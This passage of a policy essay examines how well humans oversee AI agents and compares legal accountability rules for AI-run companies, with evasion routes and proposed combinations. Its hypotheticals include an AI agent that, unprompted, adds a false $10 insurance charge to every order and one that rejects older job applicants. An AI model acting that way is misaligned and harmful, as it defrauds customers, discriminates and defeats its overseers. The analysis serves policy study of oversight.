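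Some of the results are more encouraging. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, which supports the Act's requirement that overseers be competent. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the rise. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak. The tasks were also artificial, and a professional who knows her company's billing system might do better.

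Expertise doesn't remove automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the AI made them less accurate overall, since it may have prevented more errors than it caused.

Oversight worked much better in a study of court files. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared reviewers with and without an AI assistant as they checked whether debt collectors' filings met the legal requirements for winning by default. In a sample of 204, the assisted reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the claim was too old. They were also 24% to 34% faster.

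These reviewers were checking documents that debt collectors had filed, not an AI agent's own actions. Each question was narrow, and the answer was usually in the file. This suggests that overseers do better when given a specific question and the relevant evidence than when asked to approve finished work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding from Google DeepMind. People checking the accuracy of AI outputs relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when the assistant showed only search results and evidence.

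*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives less reason for optimism. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people across eight sets of safety-related tasks. With the kinds of AI assistance it tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when they became more accurate overall. A company's overseers could therefore become worse at catching the mistakes that only a human would catch, while the company truthfully reported that they had become more accurate.

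Most of this evidence comes from experiments that lasted hours. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect oversight to get worse with long use. They argue that people who approve one request after another stop reading them, and that people who no longer do a job themselves lose the skill to judge it. Their position paper draws largely on older research about automation, but the mechanism is plausible. An overseer at an automated company might never have done the work she is checking.

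### How much one person can check

Even a perfect overseer would not have time to check everything an agent does. Suppose the charger company's agent carries out 10,000 transactions a day, and a reviewer takes two minutes to check each one. In eight hours she can check 240, or 2.4% of the total. Checking them all would take 42 reviewers, which would remove most of the savings from using an agent.

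Two minutes may also be too short. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include getting the agent to write the code as well as reviewing it, but at that pace one person would cover only 44 transactions a day.

Suppose 1% of the transactions, or 100 a day, contain an error. A random sample of 240 would include 2.4 of them on average. If the reviewer caught 39% of those, as the programmers did, she would correct about one error a day and leave the other 99 uncorrected. The company has to choose which transactions she sees, and that choice may matter more than the choice of reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about public services, where oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers.

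**Random sampling** is a good way to discover common errors, though it corrects few individual ones. With 100 errors a day, the sample has a 91% chance of containing at least one, and a reviewer with a 39% catch rate has a 61% chance overall of noticing at least one. She can then have the agent fixed. Sampling does little about a rare disaster, because a single ruinous transaction has only a 2.4% chance of being in the sample. The review also usually happens after the transactions, when the money may have gone. Reed and colleagues argue that such retrospective oversight becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI.

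**Value limits** send every large transaction to a human before it goes through. If 200 of the day's transactions are for more than $1,000, the reviewer can check them in under seven hours. But if the agent overcharges each of the other 9,800 customers by $5, it takes $49,000 a day without her seeing any of the overcharges. A dollar limit is also badly suited to the uses the AI Act lists. Rejecting a job applicant costs the company nothing, so the rejection would never reach her.

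**Review of exceptions** relies on software to flag whatever looks wrong. This makes much better use of the reviewer's time, as long as the software can recognize the errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that 80% of flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of those. Suppose the charger company's software can detect half of the 100 daily errors. At those rates, it would flag 40 real errors and raise 10 false alarms. The reviewer would check all 50 flags in 100 minutes and correct 32 errors, compared with about one from random sampling.

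However, 60 errors would never reach her, and nothing in her queue would reveal them. She could spend the rest of her day on a random sample of 190 unflagged transactions, which would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of these errors. The simulation supports combining the two methods. When people reviewed only flagged cases, the number of jurisdictions that met their target for payment errors fell from 21 to 17 as the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged fell from 100% to 60%. When people also did ordinary review, the number fell from 27 to 25.

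The table shows what each method would do about three different failures.

| Failure | Random sample of 240 | Review above $1,000 | Review of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 customers pay $5 too much | Probably includes one | Misses it | Finds it if the software compares prices with the list |
| One $50,000 payment to a fake supplier | 97.6% chance of missing it | Sends it to the reviewer | Finds it if the supplier looks unusual |
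| The agent rejects older job applicants | May include some, but each rejection can look reasonable | Misses it | Finds it only if somebody told the software to compare ages |

All three methods are poor ways to detect the discrimination in the last row, because the evidence appears only across many decisions. The reviewer would do better to compare rejection rates by age once a week, which might take her an hour.

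The choice of software also affects how many people the company needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day and two minutes per review, the company would need 17 reviewers for the first system and 13 for the second.

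### When an overseer is more than someone to blame

Artzt and deVadoss propose in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight counts only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. The AI Act deals with information and authority. It doesn't mention time, although a regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes a manageable workload.

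Suppose the charger company makes its student packer the overseer of the agent that screens job applicants. He has a password that lets him reverse its decisions. He works four hours a week and the agent rejects 1,000 people a week, so he would have about 14 seconds for each even if he did nothing else. If the agent turns out to have been rejecting everybody over 50, the company can point to a named human who had the power to intervene and didn't. This leaves him worse off than the many nominee directors who are paid a fee for lending their names.

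Time, information and authority are still not enough. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could read the code, change it and take as long as they needed, and they missed most of the hidden defects. A regulator that wants to know whether oversight works therefore has to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. The questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) show what a thorough checklist for hiring might contain. They include whether overseers can adjust the AI's rankings and how the company trains them to interpret its output. A regulator could learn from the answers that the packer had no training, but not how many bad rejections a trained recruiter misses.

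A company could cheaply test whether its human oversight works by planting errors. Suppose it hires an experienced recruiter for a day a week, gives her the rejection rates by age and sex, and lets her pause the agent without asking anyone. Each month it slips 20 plainly wrong rejections into the files she reviews. If she usually finds 15, the company has evidence that its oversight works. If she finds none one month, it has good reason to ask her what happened. Penalizing her would be fair if she had stopped looking. The standard for deciding this could resemble the "reasonable steps" duty of British senior managers.

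If she looks carefully and still finds only 5 of the 20 errors, the fault lies with whoever saw that result and kept the agent running, knowing that three-quarters of such errors were getting through. That person should answer for the applicants the agent wrongly rejected. A law could ensure that someone is accountable by requiring a named director to receive the test results and sign the decision to keep using the agent.

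## How the thresholds compare and how each can be evaded

Anyone who drafts an accountability threshold must decide which companies it covers, who can serve as the accountable person, what that person has to do, what they can lose, and what happens if they die, resign or disappear. Requiring a director to sign off on test results settles only the third of these. The table compares existing laws and current bills on all five choices. An empty cell means that the law or bill has no specific rule on the point.

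| Law or bill | What triggers the duty | Who must answer | What they must be able to see or stop | What they can lose | If they die, resign or vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US LLC law | Forming an LLC | A member, which can be another LLC | | What it invested | The LLC dissolves after a set period without a member, unless its agreement overrides this |
| UK company law | Forming a company | One human director, living anywhere, for any number of companies | | Fines, a ban, damages owed to the company | The government can order a replacement |
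| Irish company law | Forming a company | One director living in the European Economic Area, or a €25,000 bond; usually at most 25 companies per director | | Fines, a ban | The company must tell the registrar within 14 days |
| UK Senior Managers regime | Running a licensed financial firm | Executives whom a regulator has approved | Reasonable steps to control their part of the business | Fines, a ban | Somebody covers until the regulator approves a successor |
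| US market access rule | Giving access to a stock exchange as a broker | The chief executive, who certifies the controls | Automatic limits that only the broker controls | Penalties fall mainly on the broker | |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Using AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring | A competent human, who need not be an employee | Understand, override and halt the system | | |
| Delaware's draft | Joining the state's trial | A human representative and contact, acting for an owner that is a company | The owner must be able to shut down the agent | The owner may have to add capital | The AIC dissolves if it loses its owner |
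| Argentine government's draft | Forming a company; using AI adds a duty to supervise it | A director, by default a human or a company | Configure the AI and supervise its results | Damages, if careless | A sole director usually needs a substitute |
| Argentina's rival bill | Algorithms run the company at least partly, and it needs no staff | A compliance officer living in Argentina | | Unclear | After 30 days, owners who tolerated the vacancy lose limited liability |
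| Ohio's bill | Using AI | The AI's owner or user, which can be a company | "Proper oversight" | Damages | |
| California partnership law | Running an unregistered business for profit with somebody else | Everyone who runs it | | Everything they own | The others still owe the debts |

Few of these laws specify both what a person must be able to stop and what that person can lose. The Senior Managers regime covers both, but only in licensed financial firms. Argentina's draft comes fairly close to covering both in other companies.

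It is unclear, though, who could answer for an automated company in Argentina. Senator Bullrich promised responsible humans, but El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the new wording would accept a natural or legal person, and that the board would need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. A competence test would improve on the general company laws in the table. But a shell company might pass it by hiring an expert for a day, unless the Senate keeps the May draft's rule that a corporate director must appoint a permanent human.

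Rules about vacancies work only if somebody notices the vacancy. *Company Officers*, guidance from the Irish Companies Registration Office (CRO), gives companies 14 days to report a change of director. If an automated company's only director dies, there may be no human left who knows the company must report it.

### One reseller under each law

Suppose an AI agent runs an online reseller that makes 10,000 sales a day, averaging $50 each. A Delaware LLC owns the reseller, and the LLC belongs to a company in an offshore centre that keeps owners' names secret. Without being told to, the agent starts adding $10 to every order for delivery insurance it never buys.

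Over 30 days the agent takes in $3 million from 300,000 orders, and nearly all of it goes up the chain to the offshore company. The reseller has $30,000 left and the LLC has $50,000. Where the law requires a human, the founder has paid a man $500 to use his name. Most customers have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, so either a regulator would have to sue or customers would have to bring a class action.

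If the reseller is an ordinary American LLC, an investigator finds its registered agent and perhaps the LLC that owns it. The owning LLC doesn't have to tell FinCEN who is behind it, so the investigator probably can't find out unless the reseller's bank kept better records. Customers can claim the $30,000, which is ten cents an order. California's AB 316 would stop the reseller from blaming its AI agent but wouldn't add anything to that sum. If the founder had used Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other, there might be no human owner to find.

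In Britain the investigator would find the nominee, whose identity the registrar has verified. He could get a ban, and a liquidator could sue him for neglecting his duties, but someone who sells his name for $500 probably can't repay $3 million. The founder should be on the register too, because she controls the reseller through the chain. If nobody reported her, the investigator would get no further than the nominee.

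In Ireland the founder could buy the €25,000 bond instead of appointing a director who lives in the European Economic Area, so there might be no director the courts could easily reach. The bond pays the registrar or the tax authority, according to legalguide.ie's *Eligibility & Residence*, so customers would get nothing from it.

The reseller couldn't join Delaware's trial if it sold to consumers, so suppose it sold only to other companies and the state had set the minimum capital at $250,000. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bars an AIC from paying its owner anything that would leave it without adequate capital, which ought to protect these customers. If the reseller counted the $3 million it owes in refunds as a liability, the rule would keep that money in the company. But an agent that treats the false charge as revenue won't count the refunds, and the draft lets the agent decide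 on payouts. The LLC has to return an improper payout only if it knew the payout broke the rule.

Customers could instead try to enforce the LLC's duty to top up the reseller's capital, which survives even if the LLC dissolves. With $250,000 in the reseller and $50,000 in the LLC, they would recover at most $1 an order. They would also have to sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, because the draft makes it the only court for disputes over an AIC's sales during the trial. An investigator could get the human representative's name from the registered agent, but the representative faces no penalty for what the AI agent did. The investigator could trace ownership no further than the offshore company, unless the committee asked who owned it before approving the trial.

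Under the Argentine government's draft, the director would owe damages if he was careless, and never logging in seems careless. The draft also makes a notice binding if it is sent to the company's registered electronic address, so a case could proceed even if only the AI agent read the notice. A court could also hold the LLC and the founder liable for using the reseller to frustrate customers' rights.

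The draft has a harsher rule for companies whose continued and main activity is crime, making their directors and owners liable for all the company's debts, except owners who prove good faith. The reseller would probably escape this rule because it mostly sells real goods. Investigators would still have to trace the founder through the chain of companies, which she could cheaply lengthen because the draft lets one single-owner company own another. Under the rival bill, investigators would at least have a compliance officer in Argentina and, if the reseller were large or risky enough, an insurer.

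Ohio's bill would make the reseller responsible, and probably also the founder, because she deployed the agent. The bill attributes assets that an AI manages to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so she couldn't argue that the money belonged to nobody. It also bars companies from using limited liability to evade responsibility for direct harm, particularly after negligent or deceptive conduct. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's protection for investors, which a claimant can overcome only by proving something close to bad faith.

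Even if a court resolved that conflict in their favour, the customers would still have to find the founder. The bill's duty to report incidents wouldn't help, because it covers serious injuries, deaths and major property damage, not false charges.

Several other laws wouldn't apply to the reseller. Charging customers isn't a listed use under the EU's AI Act, and the Hawley–Murphy bill covers only hacking. Partnership law puts personal assets at risk, but the founder avoided it by registering a company. Senior managers at the reseller's bank answer for the bank's systems, but not for what the reseller charges for delivery.

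No court appears to have applied any of these rules to a company run by AI, so these outcomes are inferences from the texts.

### The cheapest way around each threshold

Some of the evasions in this table are well documented. Others follow from a law's wording, but nobody is known to have tried them.

| Threshold | Cheapest evasion | Has it happened? | Rule that would answer it | Cost to an honest small firm |
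|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human director | Pay one nominee to direct hundreds of companies | Yes: Neville Taylor directed over 400 | A cap per person, with identity checks | Almost none if the founder is the director |
| Cap on directorships | Put all the companies in one group | Not known | Count each automated company separately | None, unless it has dozens of subsidiaries |
| Resident director | Pay a local to take the post | Yes: Singapore regulates the trade | Vet nominees and publish their status | Higher fees for founders who live abroad |
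| Named owner | Add an offshore company or a false owner | Yes: nominees and anonymous companies are common | No bank account until the chain ends at a verified human | Paperwork, delays and some refusals |
| Duty only if the company "needs no staff" | Hire a part-time packer | No: neither Argentine bill is law | Apply the duty wherever software can commit the company unapproved | New duties for firms that automate only their invoices |
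| Competent overseer | Give the overseer too little time | Not known in an automated company | Plant errors and report how many the overseer catches | Several hours a month |
| Minimum capital | Pay the money out before claims arrive | Possibly: £7.6 million was missing from 12 of Taylor's companies | Compulsory insurance, or delayed payouts | A premium, or slower access to cash |
| Personal liability for everyone who runs the business | Register an LLC | Yes: lawyers recommend it | Make limited liability depend on capital or insurance | A premium, or idle capital |
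| Approved executives | Stay out of licensed industries | Not known as a deliberate tactic | Make banks limit what an agent can spend | Higher bank fees |

Ireland's cap on directorships counts posts in a holding company and its subsidiary as one, according to the Oireachtas (2024), the country's parliament. An operator with 400 AI-run resellers could therefore put them all under one holding company and have one nominee direct them all. If the law counted each company separately, the operator would need 16 directors.

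The cap also covers shadow directors, according to the ODCE's *Directorship of a Company*, guidance from Ireland's former corporate enforcement office. This makes it stricter in another way, because a founder who secretly instructed the boards of 26 unrelated companies would normally break it. It is unclear whether she would count as a shadow director if she instructed the companies' AI agents instead.

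A cap would also make nominees more expensive. To earn as much from 25 companies as he did from more than 400, Taylor would have had to charge each of them about £10,700 instead of less than £670. He might have settled for a smaller income, so the increase could be much lower. A founder who directs her own company wouldn't pay the increase.

A fixed capital minimum is much harder on small firms. If a business's borrowing rate is 8 percentage points higher than the rate its deposits earn, keeping $250,000 on deposit costs it $20,000 a year, however safe the business is. The price of insurance depends on the risk. Suppose an insurer charges 1.5 times its expected losses for $3 million of cover. A company with a 0.1% annual chance of a full claim would pay $4,500 a year, and one with a 1% chance would pay $45,000.

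Insurance might not cover the reseller's false charge, though, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured meant to cause. Delaware's presumption that an agent intended its acts might give an insurer grounds to refuse the claim. A law on compulsory insurance could avoid this by requiring the insurer to pay customers and then recover the money from the owner.

### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

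A named director can't repay the reseller's customers, and $250,000 of capital would cover only a twelfth of their losses. Requiring both works better than requiring either alone if the director can stop the agent and has time to check what it does.

The false charge costs customers $100,000 a day. Because it appears on every order, anybody who compared a single order with the company's records would probably find it. Let *L* be the loss per day, *d* the number of days before someone stops the agent, and *C* the company's capital. The company can repay everyone if

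*C* ≥ *L* × *d*

With $250,000 in capital, the director has two and a half days, which is enough if he checks an order every day but not if nobody looks for a month.

A cap on directorships makes the daily check practical. At two minutes per company, a director of 25 companies would spend 50 minutes a day on checks, while a director of 400 would need more than 13 hours. A personal penalty for skipping the checks would give the director a reason to do them, and records that the agent can't alter would show whether he did.

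Drafters could use the same relationship to set the minimum capital. They can't know *L* in advance, but an agent can't overcharge customers by more than the company takes in. The minimum could be one day's takings multiplied by the number of days between human checks. The reseller, which takes in $500,000 a day, would need $500,000 with daily checks. A bookshop that takes in $1,000 a day would need $7,000 with weekly checks.

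The formula is only a rough guide, because a director can check an order and miss the problem. It also doesn't account for rare disasters. If one of the reseller's products caused a $3 million fire, checking orders might not have revealed the defect, and $500,000 would cover only a sixth of the damage. Compulsory insurance would cover such losses better than a higher capital minimum, which would tie up money in thousands of companies that never have a fire.

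The combination would be a fairly light burden for the bookshop's owner, who is her own director. Weekly two-minute checks would take less than two hours a year, and she might spend a few more hours testing the off switch and reading the agent's records. If she needed $200,000 of insurance and had a 0.1% chance of a full claim, the premium would be $300 on the same assumptions as before. She would also have to leave $7,000 in the business, which could be difficult in her first year.

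The operator with 400 resellers would need 16 directors, 400 insurance policies and 400 checks a day. The combined requirements would therefore cost someone who runs many companies much more than someone who runs one. Honest founders who live abroad would find it harder to comply than the bookshop's owner if they also had to hire a resident director.

Some rules weaken each other when a legislature combines them. Ireland, for example, lets a company post a bond instead of having a resident director. Insurance that covered a director's personal losses would reduce his reason to check on the agent. Unlimited personal liability combined with a low cap could leave honest companies unable to find a director they can afford.

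Argentine critics have called for parts of such a combination. Minuto Uno's *Del código al daño real* lists compulsory insurance, real-time audits and traceable decisions among the safeguards the government's bill lacks. But the organizations that want article 14 deleted argue that tougher penalties or new wording wouldn't be enough. They object that the article would leave a single nominal representative as a front, according to Minuto Uno's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs en la mira*.

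A nominal representative would do little alone. However, deleting the article wouldn't stop a founder from having an AI agent run an ordinary company and hiring the same person as its nominal director. Safeguards that apply to every company using such agents would cover that founder too.

No country is known to have tried the whole combination on automated companies, so the argument for it relies on arithmetic and on how the separate parts have failed. A state would also struggle to impose it on a company formed elsewhere. One way to do so is through payment processors, which sometimes hold back part of a risky merchant's takings to cover refunds.

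If a processor delayed each payment to the reseller by five days, the processor would hold about $2.5 million at any time, whoever owned the reseller. If that money were reserved for refunds, it would repay customers more than $8 of each $10 false charge, even if nobody noticed the charge for 30 days. An honest shop would also wait five extra days for its money, which could be serious if it had to pay suppliers sooner. A company that accepted only bitcoin would avoid the delay, but it would lose customers who wanted to pay by card.
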